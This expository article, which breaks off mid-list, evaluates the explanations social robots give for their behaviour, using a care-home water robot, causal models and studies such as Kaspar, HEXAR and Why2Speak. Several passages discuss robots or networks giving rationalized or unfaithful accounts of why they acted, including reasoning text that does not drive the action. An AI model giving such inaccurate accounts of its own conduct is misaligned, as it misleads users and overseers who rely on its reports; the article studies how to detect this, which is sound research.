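# Judging the explanations that social robots give: causal fidelity, relevance to the listener and prospective reliability

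## What a robot's explanation is, and three ways to judge it

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through social means such as speech, gaze and gesture. Social robots assist shoppers, guide museum visitors, support special-education teaching and keep older people company. Developers increasingly run them on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on data from across the internet (Doğan, Markelius and Gunes, 2026, *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*). Such a robot can reply fluently to almost any question, including "why did you do that?", but a fluent reply isn't necessarily a good one. Researchers have no agreed standard for judging these replies. One proposal uses three criteria: causal fidelity (whether the reply identifies what actually produced the behaviour), explainee relevance (whether it answers the question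 this person has) and prospective reliability (whether what it leads people to expect of the robot turns out to be true).

People mostly ask for an explanation when a robot does something they did not expect. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, gave 33 people short written scenarios about a kitchen robot. In a typical scenario, the user asks the robot to clear the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot goes to the dishwasher and opens it, even though the table is nearer. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6), which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 77%. The sample was small and came from universities, and each person answered several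 scenarios, so the true uncertainty is probably wider, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

People also want an explanation when a robot fails, even if it has given some hint of what went wrong. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports an online experiment in which 372 people watched video of a Baxter robot failing to hand over a cup that lay slightly out of its reach. The six versions of the video differed in how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and in whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in all six, but their questions varied. They asked what the robot was trying to do when it had kept moving its arm, and about its earlier behaviour when it had done nothing.

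According to *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), people who see a robot fail want information that would help them fix it, whereas people who see it do something odd but successful want to correct their understanding of how it works. Without help, they may end up with a worse one. Stange and Kopp, in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, warn that a puzzled user may suspect that the robot is faulty or, worse, deliberately refusing to cooperate.

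### Explainer, explanandum, explainee

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, review the philosophy and cognitive science of explanation and concede that there is no complete definition. *Self-Explaining Social Robots* (Stange, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) offers a workable starting point, taken from earlier work in the social sciences, by treating explanation as a relation in which someone explains something to someone. An explanation is then an account of how or why a behaviour (the explanandum) came about, which one party (the explainer) gives to another (the explainee).

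A nurse or a designer can explain what a robot did, and may do it better than the robot can. Stange and colleagues point out that when a robot explains its own behaviour, the explanandum (what needs explaining) is hard to fix in advance. It takes shape during the interaction and depends on what the listener noticed and had expected to see.

Sakai and Nagai give the example of a user who asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink, after which the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user might ask what it is doing (fetching a drink from the pantry), how it will get the drink cold (by pouring it over ice) or why it is going that way. The why-question has two readings, a distinction they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It can mean "how come?", which calls for an answer like "your younger brother drank the cold one this morning", or "what for?", which calls for one like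 "so that you can have a cold one when you go out later". Both answers could be true, but a user who wanted one would be poorly served by the other.

### The robot that passed room 12

In an invented example, a robot in a care home brings water to residents. It enters a room only if the door is open, its battery is at 20% or more, and quiet hours (13:00 to 15:00) are not in effect. At 14:00 it passes room 12 without going in, and the resident asks why.

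| Condition | What the rule requires | State at 14:00 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door of room 12 | open | open | yes |
| Battery | 20% or more | 60% | yes |
| Quiet hours | off | on | no |

Suppose the robot could answer "it is quiet hours", "I did not want to disturb you" or "my battery is low". All three answers are short and polite, and a resident who does not know about the rule has no obvious way to tell which to believe.

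People use four words loosely in this area, and they need to be distinguished before the answers can be compared. A cause is a factor that made a difference to what happened. Quiet hours were a cause of the robot passing the room, because it would have gone in if quiet hours had been off and everything else had been the same. Formal tests of causation make this idea more exact. A reason is a consideration that an agent acts on, usually something it believes, wants or intends. People ordinarily explain deliberate acts by reasons and accidents by causes. "I did not want to disturb you" has the form of a reason, but whether a robot can have reasons is disputed.

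A justification is an argument that the behaviour was acceptable. "Residents need their rest after lunch" may justify the quiet-hours rule, but it is the care home's argument for having the rule, and the robot's program does not refer to rest. Transparency is openness about how a system works and what it can and cannot do, whether or not anyone has asked about a particular act. A card on the robot's chest listing the three conditions for entry would make the robot more transparent, but the resident would still have to work out which condition had failed.

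Researchers do not always draw these distinctions so clearly. Doğan and colleagues observe that researchers often treat explainability as justifying a robot's behaviour to users, and transparency as disclosing its capabilities and limits. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, rightly separate explanation from justification. They imagine a robot, low on power, that stays where it is because a child is blocking the way to its charging station. Mentioning the child explains why the robot did not move. It also makes the robot look good, but the explanation would be just as correct if it made the robot look bad. A designer who confuses explanation with justification will be tempted to accept whichever answer excuses the robot.

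### Is it true, does it answer her, will it hold?

Causal fidelity is the degree to which an explanation names the factors that actually produced the behaviour. It concerns what happened inside and around the robot at 14:00. "It is quiet hours" has high causal fidelity because that was the only condition in the robot's rule that was not met. "My battery is low" fails because the battery was at three times the threshold. "I did not want to disturb you" is harder to judge. The rule doesn't check whether the resident is asleep or would mind a visit, so the sentence is false if it reports a judgement about her. Someone might defend it as a friendly way of referring to quiet hours, but whether "want" can have that meaning is a question about mental-state language in general.

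Explainee relevance is the degree to which an explanation answers the question this person has, in terms she can use. "My wheels kept turning" is true but useless to a thirsty woman. In the kitchen study by Wang and colleagues, participants rated the usefulness of several kinds of explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that cited only a specific action averaged 1.5, and those that cited only the robot's overall goal averaged 1.6. Explanations that picked out the circumstances that determined the decision averaged 4.4, compared with 3.9 for those that listed the robot's beliefs at length. Participants gave these ratings in a questionnaire, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped them do anything. Still, the ratings show how much the perceived usefulness of explanations for the same action can vary. Even "it is quiet hours" may not help the resident in room 12 if she moved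 in yesterday and has never heard of quiet hours, or if she really wants to know when she will get her water.

Prospective reliability is the degree to which an explanation leads people to correct expectations about what the robot will do later. A resident who hears "it is quiet hours", and knows that they end at three, will correctly expect no visit at 14:30 and a visit some time after 15:00, provided her door is open and the robot's battery lasts. "I did not want to disturb you" sounds the kindest of the three answers but helps her least in getting a drink. She may call out that she is awake and would like some water, and the robot will go past again, because nothing she says changes the setting.

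A false answer can also lead to a correct prediction. The resident, told that the battery is low, may guess that the robot needs an hour to charge and will come back around 15:00. If it comes in at 15:05, she was right by luck, and the same reasoning will fail the next day, when the robot passes at 14:00 with a full battery. So a single correct prediction is weak evidence that an explanation was reliable, and weaker evidence that it was true.

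Philosophers have long distinguished predicting from explaining. Arnold and colleagues recall the standard example of a flagpole and its shadow. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that high. Similarly, someone could learn to predict a robot's movements quite well without knowing anything about what produces them. Arnold and colleagues allow that being able to predict the movements may matter more than an explanation for some joint tasks.

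Papagni (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, puts plausibility, which robot and user build together in a given context, ahead of truth to the causes as the most important basis for explanations. This fits how people talk to each other, since they rarely check someone's explanation of their own behaviour against a record of their brain activity. But all three answers in the corridor are plausible, so the resident cannot use plausibility to tell that the one about the battery is wrong. Plausibility can still help a designer choose among true explanations.

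### From the 2018 workshop to the 2021 special issue

Much early work on explainable AI concerned software that sorts or predicts, such as a program that classifies images or suggests a diagnosis. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) proposed starting instead from how humans explain decisions and behaviour to one another. It cites an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that is directly relevant to robots: people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will expect explanations in the same terms they use for human behaviour. Sakai and Nagai report that Malle, a psychologist, had also written that people seek explanations in everyday life for two reasons, to find meaning in something that does not fit with what they know and to manage their dealings with others.

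*Explainable Robotic Systems* (2018) was a workshop at the main annual conference on human-robot interaction. Its abstract starts with mental models, the ideas people form about how a thing behaves. People base their models of robots on experience with living beings, so the models may be wrong, and people may then trust a robot too much or too little. The organisers hoped that better-designed behaviour would let people predict a robot's intentions, estimate its capabilities and perhaps correct its errors. Much of this concerns what the robot will do next, so the abstract is closer to prospective reliability than to causal fidelity or relevance to the listener.

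Researchers paid less attention to the listener. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) systematically reviewed the literature in *Explainable Agents and Robots* and found that authors stressed the need to explain things to non-experts, but only a few works dealt with fitting an explanation to the person or the context. The field was also slow to become established. Two years after the Chicago workshop, Setchi, Banitalebi Dehkordi and Khan (2020) still introduced "Explainable Robotics" as a new research area in *Explainable robotics in human-robot interactions*.

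In 2021 the journal *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* published a special issue on the topic, edited by de Graaf, Malle, Anca Dragan and Tom Ziemke. Their opening article is de Graaf, Dragan and colleagues (2021), *Introduction to the Special Issue on Explainable Robotic Systems*. The article by Arnold and colleagues in the same issue contains an early statement close to the three criteria, though it groups the requirements differently. Arnold and colleagues require an explanation to be accurate about how the robot came to act, the purposes the action was designed to serve, and the norms the system took into account. They add the practical conditions that the explanation must suit what the listener already understands and arrive in time to be useful.

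The paper's scheme includes causal fidelity almost unchanged. Prospective reliability appears under purpose, where the paper notes that a causal account of ongoing action carries "implicit commitments to what will happen" as the robot goes on operating. Explainee relevance ranks lower, as part of putting explanation into practice, but one of the paper's own cases suggests it deserves a higher place. Near Los Angeles, a bystander to a fight wanted the police, so she pressed the buttons on a robot that patrolled a boardwalk and advised people not to litter. The robot did not call the police and continued along its route. Even a complete and accurate account of its litter patrol would have been little use to her unless it told her at once that the buttons did not reach the police.

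None of the three criteria is specifically about norms, but the causal one still applies to explanations that cite them. Arnold and colleagues say that an explanation in terms of norms is still mainly a description of why the action occurred, and they call talk of norms "crass and manipulative" where no norm guides the system. Their test is therefore causal. An explanation that cites quiet hours passes this test because the norm is written into the robot's rule. The three criteria don't address whether the care home ought to have such a rule, which the resident of room 12 might reasonably want to dispute.

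The technical half of the same article describes a robot whose designers write its goals and norms as explicit logical formulas, which give a true explanation something definite to refer to. Many newer social robots have no such formulas. Doğan and colleagues are concerned that explanations which a foundation model produces after the fact may be rationalizations, accounts that make behaviour seem sensible without coming from the process that produced it. They add that tailoring an explanation to different users while staying faithful to what the underlying model is doing is an open and largely unexplored problem. Explaining a robot's behaviour can be difficult even when its decision process is explicit. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026) points out that the causes often lie in a sequence of earlier decisions, which the robot made on noisy and uncertain information.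 Even the water robot, with one rule and three conditions, has three possible answers of which two could mislead the person who asked.

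## Causal fidelity: does the explanation name what produced the behaviour?

An explanation can be true but lack causal fidelity if it doesn't name what produced the behaviour. Suppose the resident of room 12 asks why the robot went past at 14:00, and the robot answers "your door is open". The door is open, but the robot needs an open door to come in, so the open door can't be what kept it out.

Fidelity also differs from completeness and detail. A complete explanation names every cause, so an answer that names only one of two causes is incomplete even if that cause is correct. Detail is how specifically an explanation describes what it names. "The quiet-hours setting has been on since 13:00:00" is more detailed than "it is quiet hours", but it names the same cause. An explanation could also give a reading to three decimal places from a sensor that played no part in the behaviour.

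Deciding which factors produced a behaviour requires a test. Several research groups that build self-explaining robots have taken theirs from structural causal models, which define "what would have happened otherwise" precisely enough for a computer to work it out.

### The care-home rule as an equation

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with rules that say how the others fix each one. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates the variables that outside factors determine from those that the model's own equations determine. In the care home, the outside factors are things like the time of day, how the staff left the door and when the robot last charged. They settle three variables inside the model. Door is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. Charge is 1 if the battery is at 20% or more and 0 if it is lower. Quiet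 is 1 during quiet hours and 0 the rest of the day. Whether the robot enters the room follows from these three:

Enter = Door × Charge × (1 − Quiet)

If any condition fails, one of the terms is 0, so the product is 0 and the robot goes past.

An intervention sets one variable by hand and leaves the rest of the system as it is. In the model, this means replacing the equation for that variable with a fixed value and recalculating whatever depends on it. Unlike the equations of ordinary algebra, these work in only one direction, just as a flagpole's height determines the length of its shadow but not the reverse. If a nurse pushes the robot into room 12, she sets Enter to 1, but that does not end quiet hours.

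In case A, the battery is at 60% and quiet hours are on, as in the original example. Changing each condition in turn gives the following results.

| Change | Door | Charge | Quiet | Enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shut the door | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drain the battery | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch off quiet hours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last change gets the water to the resident. This is the "but for" test, which lawyers also use. The robot would have come in but for quiet hours, so quiet hours were a cause, and the door and the battery were not.

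### When either of two things would have stopped the robot

Case B is the same except that the battery is at 15%. The robot again goes past, but now no single change would have brought it in. Charging the battery leaves quiet hours on, switching off quiet hours leaves the battery low, and shutting the door doesn't help. The "but for" test therefore finds no cause, although the robot had two good grounds for staying out, a situation philosophers call overdetermination.

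Halpern's definition deals with such cases. It revises one that he and Judea Pearl had published in 2001 and already amended in 2005. To find out whether a set of factors caused an outcome, one checks three conditions:

1. The factors and the outcome all actually occurred.
2. Some other setting of those factors would have prevented the outcome. While testing this, one may hold any of the remaining variables at the values they actually had.
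3. No smaller part of the set passes the first two conditions.

In case B, the low battery and quiet hours are jointly the cause. Both were present and the robot did go past, so the pair meets the first condition. With the battery charged and quiet hours off, the equation gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the robot comes in, so the pair meets the second. Neither factor meets the second condition alone, even with the other variables held at their actual values, so the pair also meets the third. Adding the open door to the set would break the third condition, because the pair meets the first two without it.

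Halpern gives the example of a forest that burns down after an arson attack and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. He calls the two together the cause and each of them "part of a cause", and notes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. Earlier versions of the definition counted the arson and the lightning as separate causes, because they let us test each by supposing that the other had not happened. The revised version lets us hold other things fixed only as they actually were.

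Holding the actual facts fixed matters when one factor produces an outcome before another can. In an example that Halpern takes from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the "but for" test, because the bottle would have broken without it. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw, not Billy's, counts as the cause.

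The same thing can happen inside the water robot. Suppose its program checks the battery first and, if the charge is too low, moves on without checking for quiet hours. A model of this program could have one variable for whether the battery check stopped the robot and another for whether the quiet-hours check did. In case B, the first is 1 and the second is 0, because the program never reached the second check. Holding the second variable at 0 and charging the battery would leave nothing to stop the robot from entering, so the low battery is the whole cause. Switching off quiet hours makes no difference, whatever else is held fixed. "It is quiet hours" therefore names no cause under this program but part of the cause under the other, even though both programs let the robot in under the same conditions.

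One fair objection is that the verdict depends on who draws up the model. Halpern accepts and defends this dependence. He argues that if a model of the forest fire includes variables for how the fire came about, its makers evidently care about the mechanism, so the answer should reflect it. He also concedes that he knows no way to show that a definition of causation is right, only that it is useful. The objection is weaker for a robot with a written program than for a forest or a human brain, because a developer can look up the order of the program's checks. Someone still has to decide which variables to include, and should publish that decision with any verdict that rests on it.

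### Scoring the three answers

Once the causes have been identified with a model, two fractions are enough to score an explanation. Precision is the share of the cited factors that are causes, and recall is the share of the causes that the explanation cites. The terms come from research on search engines, where precision is the share of results that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant pages that are found. If the cause is a set of factors, as in case B, each factor in the set counts as one cause.

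The table gives precision and then recall for each of the robot's possible answers. "I did not want to disturb you" appears twice because its score depends on what it means.

| Answer | Case A | Case B, no set order of checks | Case B, battery checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is quiet hours" | 1, 1 | 1, ½ | 0, 0 |
| "My battery is low" | 0, 0 | 1, ½ | 1, 1 |
| "I did not want to disturb you", as a judgement about her | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
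| "I did not want to disturb you", as a phrase for quiet hours | 1, 1 | 1, ½ | 0, 0 |

Merging precision and recall into one number would be a mistake. A robot that recited all three of its conditions every time would always have perfect recall, but in case A its precision would be only one third, and the resident still wouldn't know which condition had failed.

Low recall is often harmless. If the robot does come in at 11:00, all three conditions hold, and each passes the "but for" test because changing any of them would have kept the robot out. The explanation "Your door was open" has a recall of one third, but few people would want to hear the other two causes. Low precision is much harder to excuse, because the robot has named something that made no difference.

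### From a causal model to a spoken answer

To answer the resident, a robot has to work out what would have happened if some detail of a past event had been different. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, place this on the top rung of a "ladder of causation" that they take from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A system on the lowest rung only detects regularities. On the middle rung it can predict the effects of its actions, and on the top rung it can also work out what would have happened had it acted differently. The review places six of the nine ways it classifies of representing a robot's knowledge for explanation on the middle rung and three on the top.

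The humanoid robot Kaspar illustrates the basic method with a model small enough to write out in full. In *Kaspar Causally Explains*, Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues describe the system, which they designed for games in which autistic children practise seeing things from another's point of view. Kaspar asks for a picture of a particular animal and, if it can't see the picture, gives a reason such as "you are holding it too high". The rule is like the water robot's, but with eight conditions instead of three. Kaspar must be awake, with its eyes uncovered and its view unobstructed, and the picture must show the right animal and be at the right position, height, distance and rotation.

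A human operator types in the state of each condition. A program builds the causal model from these values, checks whether Kaspar can see the animal and, if not, works out the causes. If Kaspar is asleep and the picture is too far away, for example, the program finds two separate causes, because it uses an earlier version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. To avoid overwhelming the child, Kaspar gives only one, which the program picks from a ranking by experts. The child can correct that problem, and the program then runs again and may produce the next reason. By the score above, Kaspar's first answer in this example has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½.

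Araujo and colleagues showed 20 adults from two British universities 16 videos of Kaspar explaining itself. The participants rated the explanations above neutral for every video and on every item of a satisfaction questionnaire, including one about accuracy. These ratings are evidence that people liked the explanations, but not that the explanations were faithful, because the study had no false ones for comparison. An extended version of the paper gives better evidence of fidelity, a proof that the program's causal analysis is correct for the four games. However, the proof only covers the step from the typed values to the causes. If the operator types "too high" when the child is holding the picture too low, Kaspar will give the wrong reason, even though it derives that reason correctly from what was typed.

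#### Searching a behaviour tree

Many robots already contain a behaviour tree, from which a program can build the model automatically. The tree is a diagram of tasks and subtasks that controls what the robot does next. A signal passes from the top down to the leaves. Each leaf checks a condition or carries out an action, then reports whether it has succeeded, failed or is still running. A "sequence" runs its branches from left to right and stops as soon as one fails. A "fallback" tries each branch in turn until one succeeds. The water robot's tree could be a single sequence that checks the door, checks the battery, checks that quiet hours are off and then enters the room.

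An older method for explaining behaviour trees answers "why are you doing this?" by naming a task higher up the tree, such as "because I am doing the water round". It cannot answer "why didn't you come in?". *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a five-step method that can.

1. While the robot works, it records every change in the tree and in the variables that describe its surroundings.
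2. A program turns the tree into a causal model, with variables for whether each part ran, what it reported and what it decided. The developers add what they know about the world, including which variables each leaf reads or changes. The model has separate copies of a variable for different moments, so that a cause always comes before its effect.
3. The user's question takes the form "why A and not B?", for example "why did you go past and not come in?".
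4. The program restores the model to the moment in question.
5. It then changes one earlier variable at a time, recalculates, and keeps every change that would have led to B. If it finds none, it tries pairs, then larger sets, up to a limit.

Each result contains a reason and what would have happened otherwise. The paper's example is a robot that runs memory exercises and ends a session instead of repeating a sequence of symbols. In words, its explanation would be that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. The user can then ask why the frustration level was 0.8, and so follow the causes back in time.

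If the search were applied to the water robot's three conditions, it would find quiet hours in case A. In case B, it would find nothing at the first level and the pair of causes at the second, which agrees with Halpern's result for a program with no set order. But the search does not hold other variables at their actual values, so it would return the same pair for a robot that checks its battery first. It would then cite quiet hours as a cause even though the program never checked for them.

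To test the method, the researchers ran a behaviour tree in simulation, changed one variable at the start and ran it again. If the behaviour differed, they had the program explain the first difference and checked whether the changed variable was among the reasons it gave. Behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons with randomly generated trees, and in 196 of 200 with the memory exercise, which had a tree of 33 nodes and a simulated user. The program found the changed variable in all of these cases and never took longer than 1.3 seconds.

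A perfect score is not very surprising, because changing the variable back would restore the original behaviour and the search tries every single change that its model allows. It should therefore succeed whenever the model is complete. The test confirms that the program does what its designers intended, but it can't show how well the method would do with an incomplete model, which is more likely outside a simulation. Love and colleagues acknowledge that the "causal fidelity" of their explanations depends on that of the knowledge developers supply. If the developers forget to record that an action changes a certain variable, the search will never consider causes that work through that effect.

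The test also measured only recall, so a run counted as a success however many other reasons accompanied the right one. The memory exercise produced almost ten explanations on average and sometimes as many as 37. The extra reasons were not necessarily wrong, since each passed the "but for" test in the model. Many are links in the same chain, such as "because the step before this one succeeded". But a robot should not recite 37 reasons, and the test does not cover how to choose among them.

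#### Separate explainers for separate parts

A robot that navigates, talks and plans runs several kinds of software, and one causal model may not cover them all. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave each part its own explainer, using a TIAGo mobile robot in a studio apartment. A causal model based on the behaviour-tree method explained how the robot asked people for help. Language models explained its planning and navigation, a fixed template covered speech, and a statistical method identified the ingredient that had mattered most when the robot recommended a pizza. When someone asked a question, a selector checked for a failed skill or an invalid plan and passed the question to the matching explainer. If it found neither, a language model chose the explainer.

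The researchers deliberately created about 20 situations so that they would know the right answers in advance. They put obstacles in the robot's way, shortened time limits and inserted faulty plans. Three versions of each task and three wordings of each question produced 180 explanations per method. For comparison, they had a single language model read all the logs, and also tried a version that ran every explainer and used a language model to merge the results. Three of the paper's authors graded the explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and almost never disagreed.

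| Method | Named the root cause | Contained something false | Named the cause and nothing false | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| One language model, all logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |

The last row shows why recall is not enough. The merged explanations named the root cause almost as often as HEXAR's, but nearly a third of them also contained something false. In one run, the robot failed to fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables navigation. Both explanations gave that reason, but the merged one also said, incorrectly, that the robot's plan was wrong, which would have led anyone who believed it to look for a second fault.

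This is the strongest test of fidelity among the three evaluations, because it used a physical robot and counted false statements as well as missing causes. However, the 180 explanations came from only 20 situations in one apartment, so they are not 180 independent trials. Each situation also had one designated root cause, so the results don't show how HEXAR would handle a case like B.

### Controllers with no labelled variables

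All these systems start from named variables. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. It may contain millions of numbers, none of them labelled "quiet hours". A cause is still defined the same way, but it is no longer obvious what to intervene on.

The input is the easiest place to intervene. Suppose the water robot learned its rounds by imitating staff, and the care home dims the corridor lights during quiet hours. An engineer could replay the recording from 14:00 with the lights brightened and see whether the network steers the robot into room 12. If it does, dim light was a cause. Quiet hours were an earlier cause, because the lights would have been bright without them. "It is quiet hours" would then be a faithful explanation of this one event, but "I never go in during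 quiet hours" would be false. The robot would enter at 14:00 if someone turned up the lights, and would stay out at 17:00 if a bulb failed.

*From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) formalises this approach. It treats a whole episode, from the first camera image to the failure, as a structural causal model whose equations come from the network and a simulator. The failure might be a gripper coming too close to someone's hand, or a robot dropping a knife. Halpern's revised definition then determines what counts as the cause of the failure. The method requires a simulator good enough to replay the episode, and any error in the simulator carries over into the judgement about the cause.

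The choice of variables matters even more here than for a written rule. If each pixel is a variable, a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of them. Changing a single pixel will almost never alter what a robot does, and there are already about 1.26 billion possible pairs to try. A resident would also learn little from a list of pixels. Engineers therefore need larger units, such as "a hand" or "dim light", and have to show that they can change one of these without changing anything else in the image.

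Researchers can also intervene inside the network. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) identifies internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as "slow" and reports that altering it changed the robot's movements to match, without further training. This is good evidence that the concept can affect how the robot moves, but it does not show that the concept caused the robot's behaviour on a given occasion. To support "I moved slowly because I was being careful", one would have to rerun that particular episode with the activity reduced and find that the robot speeds up.

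Some networks write out their reasoning before they act, and this text could serve as an explanation of the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes how to test whether the reasoning influences the action. The tester overwrites a step in the reasoning, such as changing "keep to the lane" to "turn right" for a self-driving car, and checks whether the car's path turns right as well. If the path stays straight, the network must have made its decision in some other way. The paper distinguishes this strict kind of faithfulness from a weaker kind that can be assessed by reading the reasoning alongside the action. It describes the strict test as generally impractical as a direct training target, so its method trains for a relaxed version instead.

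Checking an explanation against the correct answer cannot replace the strict test. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding good outputs, made stated reasons name the correct category more often. The researchers then used probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. At the end of the reasoning, this activity agreed with the stated reason, but the network had by then processed its own text, so the probes may only have been detecting that text. There was little such agreement before the reasoning began. The paper concludes that the networks probably constructed their reasons along the way, and warns against treating better agreement with the correct labels as a sign of greater faithfulness. An explanation may well name the right cause by coincidence, and it will then be right only as long as the coincidence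 holds.

One way to establish ground truth is to cause the behaviour deliberately, as in the HEXAR study. Whoever put the obstacle in the hallway knows why the robot stopped without having to inspect its internals, provided that the robot doesn't stop when the obstacle is absent. This works for learned controllers as well as written programs, but only in situations that someone thought to set up. To find the cause of any other behaviour, engineers have to replay the episode with changes.

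A third possibility is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the controller and is easier to search. Marfil and colleagues describe one such scheme, in which the surrogate generates a candidate change to the situation and the real controller then responds to the changed situation. This second step is essential because without it the explanation would be faithful to the surrogate and might have little to do with the robot.

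### Does every explanation fail because it simplifies?

The explanation "It is quiet hours" leaves out the clock that started them, the manager who introduced the rule and the programmer who wrote it into the robot, though all of these affected what happened at 14:00. If a faithful explanation had to mention everything that affected the behaviour, no explanation would be faithful, and the criterion would not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

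All explanations leave things out, as the objection says, but omitting a cause is a different fault from naming something that was not a cause. Omission lowers recall, while misattribution lowers precision, and the need to simplify does not excuse misattribution. "My battery is low" is no simpler than "it is quiet hours", and in case A it is wrong. Kaspar gives one of two reasons without saying anything false, whereas the merged explanations in the HEXAR study often included the right reason but went wrong by adding to it. Describing a cause loosely is not a fault. In case B, "my battery is low" leaves out the 15% figure but still names a condition that helped keep the robot out.

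The objection also applies to the list of variables, which is a simplification too. A model with three conditions already leaves out the manager and the programmer, so a fidelity score is always relative to a stated list. Recall in particular means little without one, because the causes of anything have no natural end. But a given list is still enough to settle many questions. For example, no sensible addition to the water robot's model would make a battery at 60% the reason it went past.

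Some omissions are nevertheless serious, and the model can help to find them by showing whether the behaviour changes when the cause named in the explanation is changed. In case A, switching off quiet hours brings the robot into the room, so leaving out the manager and the clock does little harm. In case B, the same answer is just as precise, but switching off quiet hours does not bring the robot in, because its battery is still low. A resident who hears only "it is quiet hours" will naturally assume that this is the full explanation and expect her water soon after three. If the robot had said "the only reason is quiet hours", its explanation would have been false as well as incomplete.

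## Whether "I wanted" and "I thought" can be true of a robot

"I did not want to disturb you" may be completely faithful to the cause of a robot's behavior or not at all, depending on what "want" means when a robot uses it. A timer kept the robot out of room 12, and a timer has no desires. People often explain each other's conduct by beliefs, desires and intentions, and many researchers would like robots to explain themselves the same way. A robot that does so may be saying something false about itself, or it may be describing its program in everyday words.

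### De Graaf and Malle's argument

De Graaf and Malle set out their argument for reason explanations in 2017. In outline:

1. People treat autonomous, intelligent robots as intentional agents, which act on beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. People explain what intentional agents do by citing their reasons.
3. So these robots should explain themselves by citing reasons.

De Graaf and Malle's original version of the first premise is more guarded. Páez's *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* quotes them as writing that autonomous systems "will almost always exhibit some indicators of intentional agency", such as planning or taking the initiative. They add that people apply the human framework as soon as these signs lead them to regard the system as an intentional agent. A resident who never comes to see the water robot that way is therefore not a counterexample to the premise.

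Páez finds the evidence that people do see robots that way inconclusive. Much of it comes from questionnaires, and a person who reads "what does the robot want?" may infer from the question that it wants something. Brain imaging does not rely on what people say, but he sees a similar weakness in it, because participants may be using some other kind of reasoning during the task. The imaging results also conflict. In one 2008 study he cites, more human-like machines produced more activity in regions associated with working out others' intentions. In another from the same year, such regions did not respond to artificial agents, however human they looked. His evidence stops in 2019, before robots could converse as fluently as they do now.

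#### What people expect a household robot to say

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested the premise without asking anyone whether robots have minds. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: Toyota's HSR, a machine-like robot with a gripper arm; Nao, a small humanoid; or Nadine, which looks like a woman. Participants wrote three words describing the robot, then the explanations they would expect from it for 10 actions, such as suggesting a nearby café. The researchers classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity such as knowing, wanting or perceiving.

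| Robot | Human likeness, out of 100 | Anthropomorphic explanations | Human-like descriptions, of 180 words | Machine-like descriptions, of 180 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSR | 10 | 64% | 17 | 43 |
| Nao | 46 | 72% | 41 | 25 |
| Nadine | 97 | 74% | 57 | 17 |

Human likeness correlated with more anthropomorphic explanations, but only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.18, p = 0.018). Kopecka and Such present the study as exploratory and did not correct for the many correlations they tested. They also had only one robot at each level of human likeness, so they could not separate human likeness from the other differences between Nadine and a gripper arm.

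People described HSR in machine-like words more than twice as often as in human ones, yet nearly two thirds of the explanations they expected from it counted as anthropomorphic. People may be willing to talk about a robot's reasons without believing that it has a mind. The coding was also generous. It counted "The fridge was empty" because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and it counted "To keep the plant healthy" as an unstated desire, though someone could say the same about an automatic sprinkler. Only four of the 1,800 explanations mentioned a feeling.

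The study therefore supports the premise that people readily explain a robot's action by what the robot detected and what the action was for. This premise is weaker than the first one above.

#### Purposes and causes in traffic

Evidence on the second premise comes from an experiment about cars. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people watch short animations of traffic from above and write about the actions of a blue car. Half the writers read that it was a "self-driving car" and the other half just that it was a "car". Each saw seven of 14 scenarios and responded to four prompts per scenario:

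- describe what the car did
- explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose)
- explain how the situation influenced it (mechanism)
- describe changes that would have made it act differently (counterfactual)

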